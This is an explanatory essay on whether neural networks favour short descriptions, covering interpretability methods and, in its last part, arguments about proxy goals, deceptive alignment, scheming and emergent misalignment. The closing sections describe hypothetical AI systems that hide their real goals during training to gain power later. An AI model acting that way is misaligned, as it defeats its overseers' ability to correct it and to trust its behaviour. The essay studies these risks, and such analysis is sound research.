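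Parity is compatible with this result because the formula sets only an upper limit, so complicated functions must be rare but simple ones can be rare too. The result also concerns how networks generalise from part of a small table of inputs, and Mingard and colleagues accept that gradient descent may add further biases.

The strength of the preference depends on the architecture. Changing the starting weights weakened it in tanh networks but hardly affected it in ReLU networks. Paren describes two further studies by Teney and colleagues. In 2024, they proposed that the preference comes from components such as the activation function, the connections that skip layers and the steps that rescale activations. In 2025, they designed activation functions that make networks favour complex functions instead. If changing the activation function can reverse the preference, only some network designs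 have it. Description length can therefore predict feature use only if it is measured with a code suited to the architecture.

### Information for a limited observer

Between universal measures and pure learning speed lies *usable information*, also called V-information. It measures how much an input helps an observer who can use only a certain family V of predictors:

usable information = (lowest loss in V without the input) − (lowest loss in V with the input)

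Both losses are averages in bits. If V contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information.

In the 20-bit parity example, the input provides 1 bit of mutual information about the label. For an observer limited to linear classifiers, the usable information is zero, because no weighted sum of the bits predicts the label better than guessing. If an earlier computation supplies the parity as an extra input, the same observer gets the full bit. Computation can therefore create usable information, although it can never increase mutual information. Usable information would also differ between a visible shape and an encrypted one, a difference the information bottleneck does not capture. Paren notes that Fel and colleagues used usable information in 2024 to quantify how much computation it takes to extract a visual feature.

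Usable information still depends on which predictors V contains, whether or not training can find them. A wide enough network with one hidden layer can represent the 20-bit parity, so the usable information for the family of such networks is 1 bit, even if gradient descent would take a very long time to reach the right weights. Capturing that difficulty would require restricting V to predictors that a given training procedure reaches from a given number of examples. The result would be very close to a prequential code.

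### Is the description-length account circular?

Explaining a network's choice of features by their description length is circular if the measured length already reflects that choice. This is partly true of Kharitonov and Chaabouni's code lengths, which came from networks that had already learned a rule. Marty and colleagues avoided this circularity by measuring each feature separately, so their predictions could have failed.

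The compression account is related to learning speed. But unlike the claim that networks use what is easy to learn, it specifies how many more examples a feature can take to learn, for a given gain in predictivity, and still be the one the network uses.

One of Paren's experiments suggests that the exchange rate between examples and bits can be wrong. The data contained five easy parities that each matched the label 60% of the time, and one harder parity that always matched it. If the easy parities make independent errors, the best combination of them leaves about 0.87 bits of uncertainty per label, so the hard parity would save almost 7,000 bits over 8,000 examples. A transformer could learn a 14-bit parity on its own from 2,400 examples, which suggests a code of roughly 2,400 bits. Since the saving is larger than the code, the transformer should use the hard parity, but neither type of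 network learned to use a 14-bit parity from 8,000 examples, even with 100,000 training steps.

The calculation is rough, because the combined inputs were longer and the extra bits would have lengthened the hard parity's code too. But the failure is what we would expect from gradient starvation, because measuring a feature by itself leaves out how competing features slow the network's learning of it.

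A better test of the two accounts is to change how fast networks learn while keeping the data and rules the same. If networks prefer short descriptions under a fixed code, a new optimiser or a different order of examples should not change which rule they end up using, as long as they train until they fit the data equally well. If networks use the rule they learn first, such changes should affect which rule that is. Paren found that transformers learned a parity best when they trained on a tenth of the data for the first 90% of the steps and on all of it after that.

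*Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (Gangavarapu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary gradient descent with sharpness-aware minimisation, which computes each step from a nearby point where the loss is higher. In a simplified transformer, gradient descent learned the most prominent features first and the others much later, while sharpness-aware minimisation learned them more evenly. The researchers then imitated this effect in language models by repeating or augmenting the examples that models learn late, which improved accuracy on mathematics problems by up to 18% in relative terms. Both results favour learning speed as the explanation, but the studies measured accuracy and the timing of learning, not which of two competing features the final network relied on.

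To show that networks prefer short descriptions, and not just what is easy to learn, researchers would need a test in which the shorter rule is slower to learn. They could measure description length with Mingard and colleagues' method, as −log₂ P(f), where P(f) is the probability that random weights produce the function f. This measure involves no training. Researchers could look for pairs of 7-bit functions that agree on the training inputs but differ elsewhere, where random weights produce one more often but gradient descent learns the other faster when each is trained separately. If trained networks usually learned the function that random weights produce more often, they would have a preference for short descriptions that learning speed can't explain.

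## What does this mean for methods that interpret networks?

Interpretability methods are meant to explain how a trained network produces its outputs. Several of them look for the shortest explanation that fits, on the assumption that it describes how the network works. That assumption is stronger than the claim that training favours short rules, because a network could compute a short rule in a roundabout way.

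### Storing more features than dimensions

Many of these methods start from *superposition*, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated it in a small network that passes its inputs through a narrow layer and then tries to reproduce them:

x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The matrix W maps the features x into the narrow layer, and each column of W is the direction that represents one feature. With five features and two dimensions, the directions can form a regular pentagon, with neighboring directions 72° apart.

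Suppose each direction has length 1 and every bias in b is −0.31. If only the first feature is active, with value 1, its output is 1 − 0.31 = 0.69. Its two neighbours each receive cos 72° ≈ 0.31, which the bias cancels, and the other two receive −0.81, which the ReLU turns into zero. The output therefore shows only the correct feature. But if the first and third features are both active with value 1, each receives only 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, which the bias makes negative and the ReLU turns into zero. The second feature, which lies between them, receives 0.62 and comes out at 0.31, so the output shows this inactive feature instead of the two active ones.

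Such errors matter little when features are rarely active together. If each of the five is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, only about 2% of the inputs that activate any of them activate more than one.

Superposition differs from minimality because it stores features efficiently, letting a layer keep more of them instead of dropping the ones it doesn't need. The toy network needs all five features because it has to reproduce them. In a network with a narrower task, keeping features that the task never needed takes little capacity under superposition, which may be one reason why probes find so many decodable but unused features. In toy networks with 1,000 features, *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) found that more frequent features tended to be better represented, and that weight decay changed the degree of superposition. So how well a layer stores a feature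 can depend on things other than how much the output relies on it.

### Choosing a dictionary by description length

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo superposition. It approximates a layer's activations x as a weighted sum of directions from a large dictionary:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_D d_D

Each d is a learned direction, and for any given input most of the strengths z are zero. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises active directions. Researchers then name a direction, such as "legal terminology", by looking at which inputs activate it.

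Sparsity alone is a poor guide to choosing a dictionary. A dictionary with one entry for every possible input would need only one active entry at a time, but it would be a list of inputs and explain nothing. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose choosing the dictionary that gives the shortest description of the activations for a fixed level of error. Describing one set of activations takes at most about

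L₀ × (B + log₂ D) bits

where L₀ is the number of active entries, B is the number of bits needed to state each strength, and log₂ D is the number needed to say which of the D entries is active. Fewer active entries usually require a larger dictionary, so reducing the first factor increases the second. The table applies this to one layer of GPT-2, with B set to 7 bits. A token is a word or word fragment.

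| Description | Active entries | Dictionary size | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 768 | None needed | 5,376 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 65 | 25,000 | 1,405 |
| One entry per possible 128-token text | 1 | 50,257¹²⁸ | 2,006 |

(The paper gives 13,993 bits for the last row, apparently because it multiplies B by log₂ D instead of adding them.) The sparse autoencoder has the shortest description, but the other two descriptions lose no information. Part of its advantage comes from leaving 7% of the variance unexplained.

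Ayonrinde and colleagues also trained sparse autoencoders on MNIST. At the same reconstruction error, narrow dictionaries contained small fragments of digits, and very wide ones contained almost whole digits. The dictionary with the shortest description contained longer strokes that several digits share. A person might choose the same parts, but the autoencoders were trained on the images themselves, not on another network's activations, so the experiment could not test whether the strokes match what a network computes.

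The coloured digits show how the shortest description can differ from what a network uses. Suppose a layer encodes both shape and colour. One dictionary has an entry for the shape that goes with label 1 and an entry for green. Another has separate entries for that shape in green, that shape in red, and the other shape in green. Both reconstruct the activations equally well.

| Relation between shape and colour | Dictionary | Average active entries | Bits per image |
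|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | Two entries | 1.00 | **2.00** |
| Unrelated | Three entries | 0.75 | 2.43 |
| Match 90% of the time | Two entries | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Match 90% of the time | Three entries | 0.55 | **1.57** |

Sparsity favours the three combined entries in both cases. Description length favours them only when shape and colour usually go together, and Ayonrinde and colleagues present this as a way to avoid splitting features needlessly. But the lengths depend only on how often the features occur together, so they would be the same whether the network's output depended on shape, on colour or on both. If the network classified only by shape, the shortest dictionary would merge the feature it relies on with one it does not use. Ayonrinde and colleagues do not guarantee that an autoencoder's features are the true ones.

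Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether autoencoders recover features that are known in advance. They built artificial activations with 100 dimensions from 3,200 directions, about 20 of them active at a time, and gave the autoencoders matching settings. When some features were much more common than others, four types of autoencoder each explained 71% of the variance. One type recovered 43% of the true directions, but the other three recovered only 7–9%, almost all of them among the most frequent. Since dictionary size, target sparsity and error were about the same for all four, the formula above could not have picked out the best one. (When every feature was equally common, the best type recovered 99.9% of them, so failure isn't inevitable.)

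On activations from the language model Gemma-2-2B, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with versions in which they fixed some parts at random values or kept the dictionary directions within about 37° of their random starting points. The partly random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 on a test of editing the model's behaviour, while the fully trained ones scored 0.90 and 0.72. Good scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence that a dictionary has found the model's own features. Trained dictionaries may still be meaningful, because training can change the directions substantially within 37°.

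### Important features with little variance

Reconstruction also favours features that account for a lot of variance. Lampinen and colleagues' network predicted an easy and a hard feature equally well, but the hard one accounted for only about 5% of the variance. A dictionary that left out the hard feature could still explain about 95%, more than the GPT-2 autoencoder in the table does.

*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* confirms by intervention that the small signal affected the network's answers. For each feature, the researchers calculated the difference between the activations for its two values, then added or subtracted that difference. They could flip the network's answer about either feature on every test input without changing its answers about the other. The hard feature needed a smaller change because the activations for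 its two values were closer together.

Analyses that keep only the directions with the most variance can lose such a feature altogether. When the researchers kept only the top two directions, the network's accuracy was still perfect on the easy feature but at chance on the hard one. Accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until they kept at least four directions.

Measures of similarity between networks can fail in the same way. A common one checks whether pairs of inputs that produce similar activations in one network also do so in the other. By this measure, two networks that both computed parities could be less similar to each other than to a network that computed only easy features. One reason is that networks can compute the same nonlinear feature through different intermediate steps. For example, a network can compute the XOR of A and B as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without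 B, or B without A". A high similarity score may therefore reflect easy features that both networks share, and two networks may compute the same thing despite a low score.

This bias has no simple correction, because it doesn't always favour easy features. ResNets trained to report the colour, texture and shape of single objects represented shape most strongly, although they learned it slowest. Lampinen and colleagues also discuss an extreme case, homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted data without decrypting it. A system that worked this way could give correct answers while its internal states showed no recognisable trace of the features involved.

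### Splitting the weights into parts

A different group of methods looks for mechanisms in the weights. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) summarises the reasoning: if gradient descent writes mechanisms into the weights, that is the natural place to look for them. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), which writes all of a network's weights θ as a sum of components:

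θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

The components must add up to the original weights, and the network should need as few of them as possible for any one input. Each component should also be simple, involving few layers and few directions within each layer. Braun and colleagues treat these requirements as a way to find the shortest description of the network's mechanisms.

APD estimates each component's importance from gradients and keeps a preset number of components. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (SPD; Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaces this step with random removal. A small helper network gives each component an importance g between 0 and 1 for each input. Training multiplies the component by a random number between g and 1 and penalises any change in the output, so a component with a lower g can lose more of its strength. A second penalty pushes g down, so a component should keep a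 high g only if the output depends on it.

Both groups tested their methods on small networks whose mechanisms they thought they knew.

| Network | Expected mechanisms | APD | SPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five features in two dimensions | One per feature | Found, about 10% too small | Found, within 1% of the right size |
| The same, with an extra layer that copies its input | One per feature, plus one for the whole extra layer | Not found | Found |
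| 100 functions computed with 50 neurons | One per function in the input weights; uncertain in the output weights | Split the output weights into about 100 | Treated the output weights as one |

The first two rows are good evidence that SPD can recover a mechanism. The third is weaker, because Bushnaq and colleagues were originally unsure whether the output weights contained one mechanism or 100. They decided on one mechanism after seeing SPD's result, and they attribute APD's result to a badly chosen number of active components. They may be right, since SPD reproduced each neuron's contribution more closely, but a method's own result can't independently confirm that the method works. The result also depended on how strongly they penalised importance. With a weak penalty, several components shared one function, and with a strong one, SPD also split up the output weights.

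Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the approach to a language model with 67 million weights. As well as removing supposedly unimportant components at random, they search for the combination whose removal does the most damage. They explain why with a deliberately bad decomposition. It has a made-up component for each training input, which gives the right output for that input and is declared unimportant for all the others. One last component makes everything sum to the original weights. Each input then needs only one component, but the components are a lookup table and have nothing to do with how the network works. The stricter test rules this out, because leaving in some of the components made for other inputs would disrupt the output.

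Their decomposition of the language model only partly passes this test. They measured the damage with the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predicted probabilities are identical. It was 0.83 after about 20 steps of searching for a harmful combination, but 40.2 after 320 steps. Components that look unimportant one input at a time can matter a lot in combination. Complete robustness may be the wrong goal, since a search can also exploit tiny interference from parts that the network hardly uses. The researchers don't know how much robustness to require.

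Researchers also disagree about what should be short. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) argues that reducing an explanation's description length gives researchers a measurable way to improve it. Bushnaq and colleagues agree that explanations should be short, but call the length of the weights used on an input "merely a proxy" for the length of the computation. A few weights can take part in a complicated calculation once their outputs pass through nonlinear units, and nobody has a general measure of how simple that calculation is.

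Checking a suspected proxy may not require a full decomposition. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) recovers only the mechanisms that process a chosen set of data, which takes much less computing power. For the coloured digits, that set could be the images whose colour and shape conflict.

### One picture, two sets of internals

A network may also have no compact mechanism for an interpretation method to find. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) studied small networks that each draw a single picture. Each network receives a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Users of the website Picbreeder had bred such networks over many generations by picking the images they liked, and one of the resulting networks drew a skull. Kumar and colleagues gave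 the same architecture new random weights and trained it by gradient descent to draw that skull, and the two pictures looked identical.

The networks were very different inside. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers, and separate units corresponded to the eyes, nose and mouth. Changing a single weight could open the mouth and leave the rest of the skull intact. In the trained network, symmetry appeared only at the output, and changing any weight distorted the picture. Kumar and colleagues call this a *fractured entangled representation*, in which the network handles a single regularity in several disconnected places and mixes it with unrelated ones. The contrast remained when they changed the weights in random directions, so it doesn't just come from looking at individual units or weights.

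Because the two networks compute practically the same function, any measure of the function's description length gives nearly the same value for both, so it can't show how either network computes the function. Someone looking for the shortest account of the skull would propose that one mechanism draws both halves, which would be right about the bred network but wrong about the trained one.

The network was trained on every pixel it would ever have to draw, so discovering the symmetry would have helped it little. Networks that must generalise are under more pressure to find such regularities. The paper's evidence from language models is limited. In one example, GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers but gave the wrong total for the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. Separate mechanisms for different objects could explain this, but so could a single unreliable mechanism.

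The difference in structure can affect what a network does after more training. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, compared ordinary trained networks that compute |x| with networks they had built by hand so that one mechanism served both sides of zero. They repeatedly trained each network towards a slightly different slope and back, using only positive values of x, and measured its errors on negative values. The hand-built networks forgot much less. But if the new slope was too far from the old one, gradient descent broke their symmetry as well. They found a similar advantage for bred networks that draw pictures, and training new networks to imitate the better-organised representations also reduced forgetting.

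### Concept models with a bottleneck penalty

Some researchers build the explanation into the network. A concept bottleneck model first predicts named concepts, such as whether a bird has red wings, and then predicts the label from those concepts. The usual problem is leakage, where the concept scores carry information beyond the concepts. For instance, scores of 0.81 for one species and 0.83 for another would both mean "red wings", but the difference would reveal the species.

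Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, penalise I(X;C), the information that the concept scores C hold about the input X. They tried two forms of the penalty on several kinds of concept model. The table shows results for one form on a standard model trained to predict concepts and labels together.

| Data set | Label accuracy without penalty | Label accuracy with penalty |
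|---|---|---|
| CUB (birds) | 70.8% | 72.6% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 87.6% | 87.4% |
| aPY (objects and animals) | 79.7% | 86.0% |

On the bird data, one leakage score fell from 4.69 to 2.00. As the researchers replaced predicted concepts with the correct ones, the penalised models' accuracy rose steadily, while the standard model's sometimes dropped partway through.

It is less clear that compression caused these improvements. Estimates of mutual information showed the expected pattern in some models, but the standard concept models compressed the input *more* than their penalised versions did, so the training method can't have improved them by lowering I(X;C) below its usual value. Galliamov and colleagues suggest that ordinary training had discarded useful information in these models. They also tried six strengths of the penalty and found no clear pattern.

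Such a penalty also can't ensure that a concept means what its name suggests. If colour always matched shape in the coloured digits, a "shape" concept computed from colour would match its training labels perfectly and receive the same penalty as one computed from shape.

Low leakage can even be a sign that a model doesn't use its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports scores of 0.0017 and 0.0000 on two leakage measures for a model that predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that some designs deliberately include such a bypass, and that accuracy can fall substantially without it. When the named concepts don't fully determine the label, a model needs information beyond them to predict it accurately.

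### Which claims need an intervention?

A calculation can establish that a dictionary describes the activations in few bits, but not that the network computes with its entries. That claim needs an intervention, just as a claim about reliance does: the researcher changes the part that the explanation names and checks whether the output changes as predicted. For the methods above, the tests would look like this:

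| Claim | Intervention | Evidence against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The network relies on the "green" entry in a dictionary | Add or remove that direction in the activations | The label probabilities don't change, or random directions of the same size change them as much |
| Certain weight components are unimportant for an input | Remove them fully and partly, in many combinations | The output changes |
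| One mechanism draws both halves of a picture | Change the weights of that mechanism | Only one half changes, or the halves change in unrelated ways |
| A model decides by its named concepts | Give one concept a wrong value; separately, change the image but hold the concepts fixed | The label ignores the wrong value, or changes although the concepts stayed the same |

The comparison with random directions is essential, because Korznikov and colleagues' partly random dictionaries did as well as trained ones on the editing test. The test should also include images where shape and colour disagree. In the coloured digits, they match in nine images out of ten, so a combined "shape and green" entry could pass a test on typical images even if only the shape mattered. Editing activations can also create combinations that no real image produces, so recolouring the images themselves is a useful further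 check.

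## Does a preference for simple rules favour proxy goals or deception?

The features discussed so far are properties of an input, such as the colour of a digit. Similar reasoning about goals, meaning the outcomes a trained system works towards, appears in some well-known arguments about the risks of advanced AI. Their premise is that training favours simplicity, and their conclusion is that training may therefore produce a system with a proxy goal, or one that hides its real goal until it can safely act on it.

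### From short descriptions to the wrong goal

The standard version comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). It concerns trained networks that search through possible plans for one that scores well on an objective of their own, which is the network's goal. The argument can be set out in five steps:

1. Training is biased towards simple algorithms.
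2. A search procedure with a goal can be a much shorter description of good behaviour than a list of what to do in each situation. A program that solves any maze can be shorter than a list of every turn in one long maze.
3. Training selects a network by its behaviour, so any goal that leads to the right behaviour in training will do.
4. Far more proxy goals than intended goals meet this condition, so some of the proxies are probably simpler than the intended goal.
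5. To the extent that description length decides the outcome, training will favour a network that pursues a proxy.

One of the paper's examples is a cleaning robot whose goal is to fill its vacuum cleaner with dust. In training, the easiest way to do this is to clean the floor. Later, the robot might discover that it can get more dirt from a potted plant.

A second argument leads to deception:

1. After enough varied training, a network must contain information about what training rewards.
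2. The network can hold this information as part of its goal or as part of its knowledge of the world.
3. Holding it as knowledge can take fewer bits, because the network can pick up some of the details from its surroundings as it runs.
4. A preference for short descriptions therefore favours networks that behave well by drawing on this knowledge.

Two networks fit that last description. One has a goal that points to the knowledge, in effect "do whatever training rewards". The other has an unrelated goal and does what training rewards only so that training won't change that goal, which Hubinger and colleagues call deceptive alignment. Their argument about length gives a reason to expect either of these networks over one whose goal spells out everything the developers want, but no reason to expect the deceptive one in particular. They expect deception for a different reason, which is that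 once a network behaves well for its own reasons, training does little to correct its goal. They also note that looking for opportunities to defect takes computing time, so a penalty on time would make deception less likely. They describe the analysis as speculative.

### Counting the goals that would do

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, examined a related argument. A schemer, in this sense, is a system that performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. The counting argument is:

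1. A system that is not scheming needs a fairly specific goal to do well. If training rewards it for collecting gold coins, it has to want gold coins, something that closely tracks them, or the reward itself.
2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, such as making paperclips or staples, because power would help with nearly all of them.
3. So among the systems that do well in training, there are more possible schemers than non-schemers.
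4. Other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

Step 2 assumes that scheming works, for instance that performing well protects a system's goal from further training. Carlsmith also doubts the move from step 3 to step 4. If a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, we still can't infer much about where Bob ate, because he may prefer Mexican food. A large numerical advantage can also be easy to overcome. If schemers outnumbered non-schemers by 2¹⁰⁰ to 1, and each training step could halve the remaining possibilities, a hundred extra steps would cancel the advantage.

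Carlsmith gives more weight to a "hazy" version, in which the many routes to scheming mean only that we should take the possibility seriously unless we have a good reason to rule it out. Carlsmith estimates about a 25% chance of scheming for a goal-directed system that is somewhat better than humans, understands its situation, and was trained with the standard methods of the time.

The same list can support a simplicity argument. Since so many different goals could motivate a model to scheme, training can select an especially simple one.

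### Would the same argument rule out generalisation?

Belrose and Pope (2024) replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* with a parody argument that training should produce networks that overfit, because there are more ways to overfit than to generalise. Networks that generalise must compute fairly specific functions, whereas networks that overfit can do almost anything on new inputs.

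Belrose and Pope give the example of a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, so the number of functions that fit the training set perfectly has more than 430 million digits. Only a tiny fraction of those functions get even half of the other problems right, yet trained networks generalise. Belrose and Pope also cite an experiment in which Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to fail on new data. These networks fitted their training set almost perfectly but scored below 53% on new examples, where chance was 50%. A network trained in the ordinary way scored 98.5%, although many of the bad solutions lay close to the one it found.

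This is a strong objection to treating every possible network, or every possible goal, as equally likely. Belrose and Pope offer a similar parody of the simplicity argument, in which an overfitting network is "simple" because it can output a constant on all new inputs. Their parody is weaker because it ignores the bits needed to specify the training answers. Listing 992 answers takes about 14,000 bits, while a short rule for addition covers them all. A schemer wouldn't need such a list, since it could work out the right behaviour from knowing what training rewards.

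Most replies below the essay change what is being counted. One argues that simple functions correspond to more settings of the network's weights, so counting settings instead of functions predicts that networks will generalise. Mingard and colleagues' experiments with random weights support this for small networks. Another commenter argues that counting and simplicity are two views of the same thing, because "the goal is", followed by whatever bits come next, is a shorter specification than "the goal is helpfulness" and produces a random goal. A third questions what counting adds once simplicity determines how much weight each possibility gets. For example, if a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000, we can be confident that its bias is close to 0.6, even though almost every possible guess about the bias is wrong.

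The post *counting arguments in ai safety*, from May 2026, illustrates the underlying problem with Bertrand's paradox. The chance that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that just fits inside is 1/3 if we pick the chord's two ends at random, 1/2 if we pick its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if we pick its midpoint at random within the circle. The share of dangerous goals likewise depends on whether we draw goals, programs or weights.

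A commenter answers that friendly goals would be rare in almost any such space. The post's author replies that this only counts how many ways of counting make them rare. Very few of the possible genomes for animals at least as clever as a mouse would produce legs, for example, but evolution produces legs easily. Unlike Belrose and Pope, the author still accepts that counting provides some evidence. That evidence is weaker the further the chosen space is from how developers actually train systems.

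### Does training look for the shortest goal?

The simplicity arguments avoid the problem of equal weights only if training favours short descriptions, and the evidence so far is mixed. Small networks with random weights tend to compute simple functions, but gradient descent can fail to find a very short parity rule, and an easy feature can stop a network from learning a better one.

Carlsmith's preferred reason for expecting a bias towards simplicity is that a simpler algorithm uses fewer weights, leaving more available for increasing reward. This is plausible when weights are scarce. But superposition lets networks store many features using little extra capacity, and pretrained networks keep a lot of information that their task doesn't require, so the pressure to save a few weights may be slight.

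Hubinger and colleagues give a version of the argument that doesn't need this premise. Gradient descent improves a network in small steps, so it tends to build parts that are useful immediately. To pursue a proxy, a network must predict how its actions affect the proxy. To pursue the intended goal, it may also have to work out how the proxy affects that goal, which is no use until it can make the first prediction. Networks might therefore learn proxies first and the intended goal later, if at all. This argument depends on the order in which networks learn, and experiments on features support such an order better than they support a preference for short descriptions.

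The arguments also need a way to compare lengths. Carlsmith distinguishes the length of a program that does what the network does from the number of weights the network uses to do it. Program length depends on the programming language, and the number of weights depends on the architecture and what the network has already learned. A pretrained language model has detailed concepts of honesty and helpfulness, so a goal that would take a very long description from scratch may be easy for it to adopt.

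### How much simpler would a schemer's goal be?

We can reasonably expect the simplest of many goals to be simpler than one particular goal. Carlsmith tried to estimate how much simpler, and weighed this advantage against the extra reasoning that a schemer has to do.

| What changes | Assumptions | Size |
|---|---|---|
| The schemer's goal leaves out a concept such as honesty | 1% of a trillion weights store 10,000 such concepts | At most 0.0001% of the weights |
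| The goal points to a simpler concept that the model already has | 2⁵⁰ concepts, one weight per bit of the pointer | About 50 weights, or 0.000000005% |
| The schemer works out that it should do well in training | 10 of the 10,000 steps available for each input | 0.1% of the computation |

The pointer is the more relevant saving, because a schemer must also understand honesty and reward to fake good behaviour in training. The extra reasoning in the last row is far larger than either saving, so Carlsmith concludes that it probably outweighs the benefit of a simpler goal. These numbers are rough, and Carlsmith notes that a model with memory could reach its decision once and store the result.

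Whether 50 bits is a small advantage depends on how the preference for simplicity works. If a simple goal only helps by freeing weights, 50 in a trillion is negligible. But if training chose functions with the probabilities that Mingard and colleagues found for random weights, which can halve with each extra bit, saving 50 bits could make a function about 10¹⁵ times as likely. The same arithmetic applies to the schemer's additional reasoning, so the advantage disappears if deciding when to defect takes more than 50 extra bits. Nobody knows how many bits the simple goal saves or the additional reasoning takes well enough to say which number is larger.

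If training strongly favoured simple goals and "maximise hydrogen" were the simplest long-term goal, it should produce systems that pursue that goal, even if hydrogen never came up in training. Carlsmith finds this hard to believe, and most accounts of scheming assume that the goal has some connection with the training tasks. But if being prominent in training makes a goal easier to adopt, it should make the intended goal easier to adopt too.

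### Agents that learned the wrong goal

Experiments with video games show that proxy goals can occur without deception. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained networks to play simple games, then changed the games so that a proxy no longer led to the reward.

| Game | What earned reward in training | What the agent did after the change |
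|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Reaching a coin, always at the right-hand end | Ran to the right-hand end and mostly ignored the coin |
| Maze with cheese | Reaching the cheese, always in the upper right corner | Went to the upper right corner |
| Maze with coloured objects | Reaching a yellow line | Chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time |
| Keys and chests | Opening chests, with twice as many chests as keys | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests, though half the keys were useless |

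The agents could still avoid obstacles and find their way through mazes, but they pursued the wrong goal, which Langosco and colleagues call goal misgeneralisation. The agents' preference for colour over shape matches what Scimeca and colleagues found in image classifiers, which is some evidence that results about features also apply to goals of this kind.

But Langosco and colleagues did not measure the description length of any goal. They suggest that agents learn proxies that either are simpler or provide more frequent feedback. Keys might provide frequent feedback, since the agent needs one for every chest.

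In CoinRun, agents were much more likely to pursue the coin when it was placed randomly in just 2% of the training levels, and more random levels helped further. The later paper *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that placing coins anywhere in the last fifth of each level during training was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. The maze agent, by contrast, kept using location as a proxy until the region where the cheese could appear was quite large.

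These results bear on Hubinger and colleagues' worry about training on deliberately difficult cases. A goal that takes 20 bits to describe can have about a million shorter rivals, and each extra bit doubles that number. Ruling them out one by one would quickly become hopeless, but one well-chosen situation can rule out many. For example, a coin in the middle of a level counts against "go right", "go to the wall" and many stranger goals at the same time. If each situation eliminated half of the remaining rivals, 20 situations would leave about one, and 30 would probably leave none. This doesn't work against a successful schemer, which behaves in training just as a system with the intended goal would.

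The CoinRun agent also raises doubts about whether such a system has a single goal whose length we could measure. Its training method used an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which estimates future reward. The critic gave the highest value to positions next to the wall at the end of the level, and a coin made no noticeable difference to its estimates. When the experimenters made the wall passable, the actor ran through it all 114 times it got there, leaving the positions the critic valued most.

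Belrose and Pope argue that a goal is just a convenient description of behaviour and that networks have no separate slot for storing one. The CoinRun agent fits that view fairly well, but it is a small network, and Langosco and colleagues say their work does not show that agents search for plans internally. The games support a claim about visible targets such as coins and corners, but provide no direct evidence about long-term goals that a system keeps hidden.

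### Why bad advice on one subject spreads to others

Language models provide a different test of whether training favours a simpler, broader rule. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code also made it give harmful answers to unrelated prompts, such as "I am bored". This is known as emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found the same effect after training on incorrect answers in many subjects and after reinforcement learning.

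Suppose the training data consist of risky financial advice. A model could learn the narrow rule "give bad advice about money" or the general rule "give bad advice". Both fit the data equally well, because every question is about money. The narrow rule's extra condition takes bits to state and saves none on the training answers, so the general rule gives a shorter total description.

Soligo and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of solution. According to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), they found the general solution much easier to reach, as measured by efficiency and stability. Roughly, a solution is efficient if it lowers the training loss a lot for a small change in the weights, and stable if the loss stays low when the weights are disturbed. Both measures depend on the starting model, so they are closer to availability than to length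 in a universal language.

Zhang and colleagues then looked for a narrower solution by varying how the learning rate changed during training. They fine-tuned a model with 32 billion weights on risky financial advice, using five types of schedule, and looked for a run with both a lower training loss and better behaviour on other subjects than another run. The differences they found were probably mostly noise, because they shrank as the models were tested on more questions. In most of their experiments, misalignment on other subjects grew as the training loss fell. But the schedules may all have led to the same solution, so these results don't rule out a narrow one.

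*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern across Qwen and Llama models of several sizes. On a suitably stretched scale, the rate of the trained behaviour within its subject predicted the rate outside it almost linearly. Changing the learning rate, weight decay or length of training mostly moved models along this line, so the behaviour spread less only because the models had learned less of it. Training only the later layers changed the slope. Those models learned the unsafe behaviour well within its subject but showed less of it elsewhere. A narrower solution therefore exists, and whether training reaches it depends on which weights are trained.

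Pretraining may explain why fine-tuning reaches the general solution so easily. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* identified a "toxic persona" feature in the model. Strengthening this feature increased the bad behaviour, and weakening it reduced the behaviour. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified a set of persona directions before any harmful fine-tuning. If the model can already imitate a malicious character, fine-tuning only has to make that character more likely. A network without such pretraining would have to learn the general rule from scratch.

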